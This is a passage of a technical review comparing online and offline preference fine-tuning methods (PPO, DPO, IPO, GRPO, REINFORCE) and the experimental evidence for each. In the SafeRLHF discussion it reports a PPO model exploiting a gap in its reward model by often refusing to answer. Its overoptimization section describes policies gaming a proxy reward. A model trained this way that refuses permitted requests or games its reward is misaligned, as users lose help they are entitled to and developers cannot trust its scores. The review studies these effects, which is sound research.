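# On-policy sampling and the evidence for online over offline preference optimization

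## What separates online from offline preference optimization?

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then makes responses like the better one more likely. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Developers rely on comparisons partly because people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one.

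Offline methods train on comparisons within a fixed set of responses collected before training begins. Online methods have the model generate new responses as it trains and learn from judgments of those. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* describes offline training as efficient but weaker, and online training as stronger but so computationally demanding that a run can take weeks. The difference in quality is hard to explain because the two kinds of method differ in several ways at once.

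### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known early example of the full procedure is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with one labelled better, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that assigns a single score to a response given its prompt. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels,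 the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Turning pairs into scores requires an assumption about how scores and choices relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2 = r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ is

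$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin toss, a gap of one point gives a 73% preference, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser.

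The resulting scores only approximate human judgments, which are themselves noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on data from these labelers predicted their choices with 72% accuracy and other labelers' choices with just under 70%.

### The objective and its exact solution

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective is to maximise

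$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The KL divergence measures that drift as the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses sampled from the policy, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the policy could start producing unusual text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

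The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective, divided by $\beta$, equals a constant minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the short proof.

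Lowering $\beta$ shifts the optimal policy toward responses with higher reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer one earns one more point of reward. The optimal policy gives the rarer response a probability of 23% with $\beta = 1$, 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

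Computing this policy directly is infeasible for a language model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The main training methods instead approximate the policy in different ways.

### Approaching the optimum by sampling

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. When PPO trains a language model, it repeats the following steps. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the scores. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score at each point in the response. The advantage, $A$, is the response's score minus the value model's estimate. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage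 less probable.

Generating text is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch before sampling again. The policy changes with every update, and the batch gradually goes out of date. PPO limits the damage by tracking $\rho_t$, the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big].$$

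With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a token with a positive advantage more likely brings no further gain once its probability is 20% higher than when it was sampled. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit. Without any limit it was −0.39, because training failed badly on one task.

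Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 64 responses per question.

Best-of-N fine-tuning is simpler still. The model generates N responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model is trained on the highest-scoring one with the ordinary supervised loss. Methods such as RAFT and ReST repeat the cycle of sampling, filtering and training, so later rounds start from better responses.

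### Approaching the optimum by algebra

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor, in its original form, any sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained it by reading the exact solution backwards. If the optimal policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the optimal policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

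$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley–Terry depends only on the gap between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains only the policy and the reference model. Putting the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the recorded choices, just as one would fit a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

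$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, which is higher the more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. One part of each update raises the probability of the winner and another lowers the probability of the loser, and the update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the loser above the winner. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. They tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as PPO in these tests. Later direct comparisons examined how well that result held up.

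Identity preference optimization, or IPO, changes the shape of the loss. It pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO because of a weakness in DPO. If one response always beats another in the data, Bradley–Terry can fit the data only with an infinite reward gap, and DPO then drives the losing response's probability towards zero however large $\beta$ is. This is common because most datasets have only one label per pair, so a response that 80% of people would prefer is recorded simply as the winner. They argue that training a separate reward model reduces this problem because in practice the model underfits the data and its rewards stay finite, which keeps the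 policy closer to the reference model. Their evidence comes from toy problems with three or four possible actions and no language model.

### Where the methods differ

The names of the algorithms are a poor guide to how they differ. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by whether they sample new responses from the policy, whether they use each sample for more than one update, and whether they lower the probability of bad responses. Methods should also be classified separately by the source of their preference judgments.

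| Method | Where the responses come from | Who judges them | Several updates per sample? | Pushes bad responses down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO and IPO | Other models, or the starting model sampled once | People, an AI model, a reward model or an answer checker, all before training | Fixed set, no new samples | Yes |
| Best-of-N fine-tuning, one round | Starting model | Reward model | Fixed set, no new samples | No |
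| RAFT and ReST | Recent policy, resampled in rounds | Reward model | Yes | No |
| Online DPO and IPO | Current policy | Reward model, or fresh labels | Usually not | Yes |
| PPO | Current policy | Reward model | Yes, a few | Yes |
| GRPO | Current policy | Reward model or answer checker | Usually not | Yes |

DPO and IPO can be used both online and offline because their formulas don't depend on where the two responses came from. To run DPO online, one samples two responses from the current policy at each step, gets a judgment of which is better, and applies the same loss. PPO and GRPO are less flexible because their updates assume that the responses came from the current policy or a very recent version of it.

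The column on bad responses shows a difference between otherwise similar methods. PPO and ReST can both sample from the policy and score the results with the same reward model. ReST then trains only on the best responses, while PPO also makes responses that score below expectation less likely, because they have a negative advantage. Offline DPO has this negative gradient too, although it never samples anything. So if PPO beats best-of-N fine-tuning on a fixed set, the experiment doesn't show whether the sampling or the negative gradient made the difference.

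Reusing samples blurs the line between online and offline. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the two as ends of one scale. Let $s$ be the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online when $s = 1$, offline when that model is never refreshed, and semi-online in between.

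### Two meanings of "offline"

Papers use "offline" for two different setups. In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated the offline responses once before training, and the same reward model or answer checker judged both these and the online responses. In many other papers, offline means training on a public dataset whose responses came from other models. The data stay fixed in both setups, but the policy starts closer to the data in the first.

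*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two distribution shifts between the preference data and the policy being trained. The first exists before training begins if a different model wrote the responses. The second develops during training as the policy moves away from where it started. Sampling the responses once from the starting model removes the first shift but not the second, because the data are on-policy, meaning sampled from the current policy, only for the first update.

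Direct Preference Optimization describes sampling pairs from the reference model, but says users would prefer to reuse public datasets. For that case, it recommends first fine-tuning the model on the dataset's preferred responses to bring it closer to the data. A study that compares online training with DPO on responses from another source measures two effects together: the initial mismatch between the model and the data, and the failure to collect new responses as the model changes. Its result may have little bearing on a team that first samples pairs from its own model.

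Terminology adds to the confusion, because "offline" and "off-policy" mean different things. In reinforcement learning, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, "offline" and "online" usually describe whether the data are fixed or keep arriving. "Off-policy" and "on-policy" describe which policy produced the responses. A run that keeps receiving new responses from another model would therefore be online in the reinforcement learning sense but still off-policy. In work on preference optimization, "online" normally implies that the policy being trained generates the responses.

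### Fresh samples and fresh labels

Online training can also bring in new judgments, which are a separate advantage from new responses. Guo and colleagues combined the two when they trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with online DPO. At every step, the policy produced two responses and a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, chose the better one. They compared this with offline DPO on pairs that humans had labelled in advance. On a summarization task, human raters preferred the online model's output in 64% of cases and the offline model's in 8%, and the rest were ties. The online model also wrote longer responses, which raters tend to favour, but it kept its lead when the team compared responses of similar length.

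That is a large margin, but two things changed between the conditions. The online model learned from its own responses, and a different judge labelled those responses directly. Other results in the same paper suggest that the judge mattered a great deal. According to an automatic evaluation by Gemini Pro, online DPO won 82% of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L was the judge, but only 47% with the intermediate PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. All three online runs sampled new responses at every step, so with the two weaker judges, fresh sampling was not enough to beat offline DPO, which used older responses with human labels.

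The team also ran online DPO with the fixed reward model they had trained for their baseline, reinforcement learning with AI feedback. This version beat that baseline but won fewer than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with labels directly from PaLM 2-L. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the reward model being less accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on. That is plausible, though a fitted reward model may also be a worse judge than a large language model on any response. Either way, changing the source of the labels made a big difference even though the source of the responses stayed the same.

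Reward models can be updated as the policy changes. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used outputs from supervised models, but some used outputs from models trained with PPO, so part of the human feedback concerned fairly recent behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterated version of GRPO that keeps training the reward model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data. Such a method gains information during training, so it would not be surprising if it did better than one trained only on the original pairs.

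The advantage of online training is harder to explain when it involves no new human judgments. Suppose a team trains one model on a set of preference pairs with offline DPO, then fits a reward model to the same pairs, freezes it, and trains a second model online against its scores. The second model produces thousands of new responses, but their scores are derived entirely from judgments already in the dataset. In theory, the two methods can even share the same optimal policy. Yet Tajwar and colleagues, who liken the online method to reinforcement learning inside a simulator built from old data, found that sampling from the policy generally helped on problems ranging from toy examples to public instruction-following datasets. They called the result surprising because both kinds of method had learned from the same data.

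## Does PPO beat DPO when both learn from the same preferences?

PPO beats DPO in most direct comparisons. The margin is large in competitive programming and small in conversation, and DPO wins some of the tests. But PPO needs more computation, more tuning and at least one extra network, and researchers rarely give DPO a matching budget.

### What a comparison can hold equal

Researchers comparing PPO with DPO can try to match the preference data, gradient steps, KL divergence from the reference model, number of generated responses and total compute. Preference data are the easiest to match, because PPO's reward model can learn from the same pairs as DPO. The data no longer match if the reward model also learns from other data, or if PPO trains on prompts that DPO can't use because nobody has compared responses to them.

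Comparing PPO and DPO after the same number of gradient steps can be unfair to DPO, because each PPO batch contains new responses while DPO reuses the same pairs and soon overfits. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which compared the methods on a 70-billion-parameter model, tried one to three passes over the data for DPO and chose two. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) stopped DPO after one pass on programming tasks because performance was already getting worse.

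PPO and DPO are hard to match on KL divergence because the same coefficient $\beta$ doesn't produce the same drift in both. PPO applies its penalty to responses it has just sampled, so the penalty covers whatever the policy currently generates. In DPO, $\beta$ only shapes the loss on the recorded pairs. The choice of $\beta$ can greatly change the result. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons between assistant responses, and graded the results with a reward model that neither method had trained on. With $\beta = 0.1$, PPO scored 0.718 and DPO 0.611. With $\beta = 0.2$, the scores were 0.629 and 0.597, so PPO kept less than a third of its lead. Plotting quality against measured KL divergence would be a fairer test than comparing one checkpoint per method.

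Offline DPO generates no responses during training, so matching it to PPO on generated samples means changing DPO itself. PPO also uses more compute, which raises the same difficulty. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the DPO runs took 16 node-hours and the PPO runs took 50, on eight-GPU nodes and excluding the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, reports about 4 hours on one node for DPO and 28 hours on two nodes for PPO, a 14-fold difference in node-hours. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, estimates that PPO takes four to eight times as much compute as simpler methods.

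Another approach is to compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same quality. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO needs 48 GPU-hours to reach a 65% win rate on HH data and PPO needs 67, or 40% more. The absolute figures are doubtful because the paper's carbon estimates for these two methods are about twice what the stated hours imply, but the carbon estimates give the same ratio between the methods.

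None of these comparisons tests which model is better when DPO and PPO use equal compute. It also isn't obvious how to use the extra compute for DPO. More passes through the data tend to hurt, so the compute would have to go toward tuning, a larger model, or generating and judging new pairs, and with new pairs the method is no longer purely offline.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) controlled the implementation more tightly than most studies do, using the same code to load models, handle data and evaluate results for every algorithm. The online and offline runs still differed in several ways.

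| | Xu and colleagues, dialogue | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained both ways | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Online method | PPO | PPO and REINFORCE | GRPO variant |
| Preference data | Same | Reward model also learned from ratings | Same problems; DPO used pairs generated by the model |
| Length of training | DPO 2 passes, PPO 5 | DPO 2 passes, PPO two rounds with the best checkpoint kept | 3 passes for both |
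| KL control | Same $\beta$; PPO's reference model moved | $\beta$ tuned separately; PPO's reference model replaced once | Penalty in DPO only |
| Compute | Not matched | PPO about 3 times DPO | Online run about 6 times supervised fine-tuning |

### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues asked why DPO models were getting the best results on academic benchmarks when the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. They suspected that researchers were running PPO badly and that DPO had weaknesses of its own. They gave a theoretical argument, based on a toy case with three responses, that DPO can raise the probability of responses missing from the data. They then tested both methods on two dialogue datasets and two programming datasets.

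They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model generates new responses, a reward model or program tests label them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The dialogue results below come from Llama 2 7B and the programming results from Code Llama 34B.

| Method | HH-RLHF, reward score | SafeRLHF, safe responses | SafeRLHF, helpfulness | APPS introductory problems solved | CodeContests problems solved |
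|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

On HH-RLHF, PPO's lead looks smaller when GPT-4 compares the responses themselves. PPO won 57% of comparisons against the answers people preferred in the dataset and lost 22%, while DPO won 55% and lost 24%. When GPT-4 compared the two methods directly on 100 prompts, PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and the rest were ties. If both methods were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Human raters gave PPO a slightly larger lead, 45 to 29, but agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time.

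The October 2026 overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still presents that 42 to 30 split as evidence for PPO. But the result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and too few prompts to settle whether PPO beats DPO.

The SafeRLHF experiments show how much DPO's results depend on the starting model and the data. The dataset has more than 30,000 comparisons, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues labeled the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their starting model, fine-tuned on a general set of instructions and answers called Alpaca, gave safe responses 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this only to 55.4%, while PPO raised it to 99.5%.

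The team then changed DPO's conditions step by step:

- Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from SafeRLHF, which brought it closer to the preference data, raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8%.
- Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and the helpfulness score rose from −1.62 to 2.46.
- Removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised it to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell to −2.86.

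Changing the data and starting model moved DPO's safety rate by 40 percentage points with the same algorithm. PPO was less sensitive to the starting model. Switching to the safe-tuned model barely changed PPO's safety rate, although its helpfulness score rose from 1.69 to 4.47.

The table's SafeRLHF result for DPO comes from the fully filtered data, while PPO's comes from the complete data. When PPO's data went through the same filters, in a test reported in an appendix, the ranking reversed. PPO's safety rate was 94.9%, just below DPO's 95.8%, and its helpfulness score fell to −8.04. The filters had removed every pair that could train the reward model on helpfulness, so it scored only safety. Refusing to answer is always safe, and the PPO model often refused. The comparison isn't exact, because DPO started from the safe-tuned model and PPO, judging by its scores, started from the Alpaca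 one. Still, it shows that PPO can exploit a gap in its reward model more thoroughly than DPO exploits the same gap in the data.

### The settings that made PPO work

Xu and colleagues attribute much of PPO's poor reputation to its settings. They started from a basic version with a batch size of 64 and made three changes in turn. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantages to keep the size of updates steady. The second increases the batch size, to 512 responses by default, which makes each update less noisy. The third replaces the usual frozen reference model with a slowly updated moving average of the policy, so the KL penalty ties the policy less closely to its starting point.

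On APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, these settings determined whether PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning. Scores are the share of introductory problems solved by at least one of five generated programs. Supervised fine-tuning scored 38.6%, and basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Adding advantage normalisation brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference model raised it to 44.4%. Iterative DPO scored 34.2%, so a comparison with basic PPO alone would have made DPO look far better.

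The settings made little difference in dialogue. Basic PPO scored 0.706 on HH-RLHF, above both forms of DPO, and all three changes together raised its score by only 0.012. Poor tuning could therefore explain why some researchers found PPO disappointing on programming tasks, but it explains much less about the dialogue results.

### Programming

The paper's best-known result is PPO's score of 22.4% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system. Each system generates 1,000 programs per problem, checks them on public examples and submits ten for hidden tests. This result does not compare PPO with DPO. PPO training raised the starting model's score by 7.2 points.

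DPO solved no problems on CodeContests. After one pass through pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model produced meaningless fragments of code. This shows that DPO can fail badly on such data, but it is poor evidence of how much worse than PPO a working version would do. Iterative DPO scored 3.2%, also far below the supervised model.

How PPO compared with supervised fine-tuning on APPS depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory problems, slightly fewer than the supervised model's 30.0%, while iterative DPO solved 20.9%. PPO gained 2.7 points over supervised fine-tuning at 13 billion parameters and 5.8 at 34 billion. On the hardest problems, the 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 9.1%, compared with 3.9% for supervised fine-tuning and 3.7% for iterative DPO.

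These experiments don't really compare two ways of learning from the same preferences. For code, PPO used the tests instead of a learned reward model. It received a reward of 10 when a new program passed all the tests and zero otherwise, so every sample gave it new and nearly perfect feedback. Iterative DPO also used the tests, but only on five programs per problem sampled from the base model. When none of the five was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the winner, so many of the winning responses on hard problems did not come from the model. PPO also trained for 16 passes through the problems, while DPO trained for one.

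### Data, reward models and prompts

Another 2024 comparison used a 13-billion-parameter model and gave both methods the same preference data. Li credits it with separating the effects of data, training procedure and loss function. On average across datasets, PPO led DPO by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. These margins are much smaller than the ones Xu and colleagues found on programming, and because DPO did better on truthfulness, the choice between the methods depends partly on what a developer values.

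Changing the data improved results more than changing the algorithm. The team compared 14 public datasets and got the best results from varied synthetic data with separate judgments for different aspects of each response, such as honesty and helpfulness. The judge's choice between responses mattered more than the quality of the responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports an 8% improvement from better data and 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO. The review also interprets the study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, which is hard to reconcile with PPO's average lead on identical data.

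PPO uses a separate reward model and can train on unlabeled prompts, so a larger reward model or different prompts could improve the policy further. The gains from both were smaller than one might expect and mostly limited to mathematics. Larger reward models raised mathematics scores by up to 5 points but brought little improvement elsewhere, even though they were more accurate than the smaller ones. Prompts similar to the test problems also helped in mathematics, while a broader mixture of extra prompts did little for overall performance. A better reward model seems to help most when the policy can already produce some good answers in a domain and the original reward model often fails to identify them.

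### DPO, PPO and REINFORCE at 70 billion parameters

*HelpSteer2-Preference* describes a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses and rated the one they preferred from slightly to much better than the other. The team started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and trained it with DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler online method than PPO. In this version of REINFORCE, the policy generated four responses to each prompt, and each response's reward was measured against the average of the other three, without a value model.

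Language models judged all three benchmarks. AlpacaEval corrects for the length of responses, while Arena-Hard does not in the form used here.

| Model | MT-Bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Best of three DPO versions on each benchmark | 8.74 | 41.1 | 52.9 | 1,497–1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
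| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

PPO tied with the best DPO version on MT-Bench. It led by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval, which is only slightly more than the standard error of the difference, assuming the two scores are independent. Its lead on Arena-Hard was clearer, at 5.7 points, but its responses were more than 20% longer.

REINFORCE scored far higher than both PPO and DPO. It beat PPO by 13.8 points on AlpacaEval and 26.4 on Arena-Hard, although REINFORCE and PPO both sampled from the policy and used the same reward model. The choice of online algorithm therefore made a much bigger difference than the choice between PPO and DPO. The team argues that PPO's value model introduces bias and instability, whereas REINFORCE gets an unbiased baseline by averaging over other responses. But REINFORCE also generated four times as many responses per training step as PPO, so the value model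 wasn't the only difference between the two runs.

The team also tuned the methods unequally, trying 6 combinations of settings for DPO, 8 for REINFORCE and 75 for PPO, which it found more sensitive to its settings. Even with the most tuning, PPO did only a little better than DPO. REINFORCE had almost as little tuning as DPO, so extra tuning can't account for its lead.

The online methods had the advantage of extra training data. Their reward model first learned to predict human helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset, and then trained on the new comparisons, whereas DPO trained only on the comparisons. The extra stage raised the reward model's accuracy on a standard test modestly, from 92.7% to 93.7%.

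A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix again suggests that the choice of data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's AlpacaEval score fell from 40.4 to 32.6 when it was trained on pairs derived from the older ratings, and PPO's fell from 43.8 to 38.2 when its reward model was based on those ratings. PPO scored higher in both cases, but both drops were larger than its 3.4-point lead over ordinary DPO on the newer data.

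### When the ranking changes

*Tulu 3* found PPO slightly worse than DPO on average in a controlled comparison without much tuning. The paper suggested that more compute or tuning might have raised PPO's score, but judged DPO the more economical choice for learning from preferences. It kept PPO mainly for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The result is consistent with that of Xu and colleagues, who found that PPO's performance on programming depended on getting several settings right.

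Li's more recent experiments used Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO variant reached 58.0% and DPO 49.1%, averaged over three runs each. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was ahead by 1.5 points, and the online run cost 46 times as much as the offline ones. Li suggests that sampling was worthwhile only for the larger model because the smaller one produced too few correct solutions.

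The online advantage at 1.5 billion parameters didn't carry over to other tests. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the same two models scored 26.6% and 26.5%. On three tests of general reasoning, their averages differed by 0.24 points. Li argues that much of the spread on GSM8K reflects whether a model writes its answer in the required format, not how well it reasons. Online training may therefore have taught the model more about the task it practised on without making it better at mathematics in general.

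Two other online variants did much worse at 1.5 billion parameters, scoring 39.6% and 5.2%, both below DPO. By contrast, none of 19 alternative preference losses was significantly better than ordinary DPO in 100 runs, and only one was significantly worse.

Li ran no online method on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models because each online run needed two GPUs. This gap matters because the ranking of the offline methods changed with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, was the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where DPO reached 83.9%. A nine-point online advantage on a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran a much bigger sweep, which Li describes as 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, but also at a single model size. The 70-billion-parameter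 comparison from 2024 used the largest model of these tests, but its differences in tuning and reward data make it less controlled than Li's.

### Why a PPO win doesn't prove that sampling helps

These results don't isolate the effect of sampling because PPO and DPO differ in many other ways, including their loss. The large gap between PPO and REINFORCE at 70 billion parameters shows that the details of an update can matter a great deal even when both methods sample from the policy.

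PPO also uses a separate reward model, which could help for reasons unrelated to fresh responses. A network trained only to score text may generalise better from a set of comparisons than a policy that has to learn the same distinctions while also generating text. If so, labelling a fixed set of new responses with that reward model and running DPO on them might recover much of PPO's advantage. Extra prompts could also help by exposing the policy to situations that the preference pairs leave out.

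Differences in implementation can also favour either method. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival to both, reports that PPO's value model fitted badly in 16-bit arithmetic and the policy could collapse. The researchers therefore trained PPO in 32-bit precision and their own models in 16-bit. This was a reasonable fix, but it made PPO need more compute, and a team that missed the problem would have reported a much weaker PPO baseline.

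Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO comes closer to isolating the effect of sampling, because it keeps DPO's loss and changes the responses it trains on. On HH-RLHF, it raised the score from offline DPO's 0.611 to 0.678, closing 63% of the gap to PPO. Much of PPO's lead in that experiment evidently didn't depend on PPO's loss. But iterative DPO also took its labels from a reward model, trained for additional rounds and replaced its reference model after each one, so the new responses were only one of several changes.

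## Does the gap remain when only the source of the responses changes?

Online training still tends to outperform offline training when both use the same loss and start from the same comparisons. The most detailed test of this is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind. The team used IPO and four datasets to train small policies, either on fixed responses or on responses the policy generated during training. Online training did better on all four datasets, and most of the obvious explanations for the gap failed when tested. Some results point the other way, particularly those from one dataset and from larger policies.

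### One loss, two sources of responses

The four datasets contain human comparisons of Reddit summaries, helpful assistant replies, harmless assistant replies, and answers from Chat Arena, where people judge two chatbots side by side. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the human choices and used it as the gold preference model, a stand-in for human judgment. They used it to relabel every training pair. They could also use it to find the "true" preference between new responses, which a fixed set of human labels doesn't cover.

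In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a separate model of the same size learned to predict the gold labels from those pairs. The team then froze this proxy preference model and used it to label the policy's new responses. Neither set of runs received any further labels from the gold model.

The source of the labels therefore changed along with the source of the responses. The offline policy learned from gold labels, while the online policy learned from a small proxy model's predictions of those labels, which should have put online training at a disadvantage. But the proxy processes both responses together, whereas a policy trained with IPO has to score each one separately, so the proxy may have learned more from the same pairs.

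Before preference training, the team fine-tuned the starting model on all the responses in the four datasets, both preferred and rejected. Its responses were therefore much like those in the data, and the team treats the original pairs as roughly equivalent to pairs sampled from the model. This removes most of the initial distribution shift that Guo and colleagues describe, so a gap in these experiments can't come mainly from training on another model's style.

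### Quality rises and then falls

Tang and colleagues followed a 2023 method by Gao, Schulman and Hilton and compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They did not try to match compute. A policy has to move away from the starting model to improve, and its KL divergence limits how much reward it can gain. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective reaches that limit.

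As KL divergence grew, quality according to the gold model first rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. Early in training, the policy's responses resemble those the proxy was trained on, and the ones it scores higher are usually better. Later the responses differ more from that training data, and the proxy makes more errors. Training reinforces responses that the proxy scores too highly, so proxy scores can keep rising while the responses get worse. The team measured part of this process and found that the proxy agreed less often with the gold model as the online run went on.

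Offline training showed the same rise and fall without a proxy model. Its imperfect target is the limited set of preference pairs, and the policy can keep fitting them after its own responses have stopped improving.

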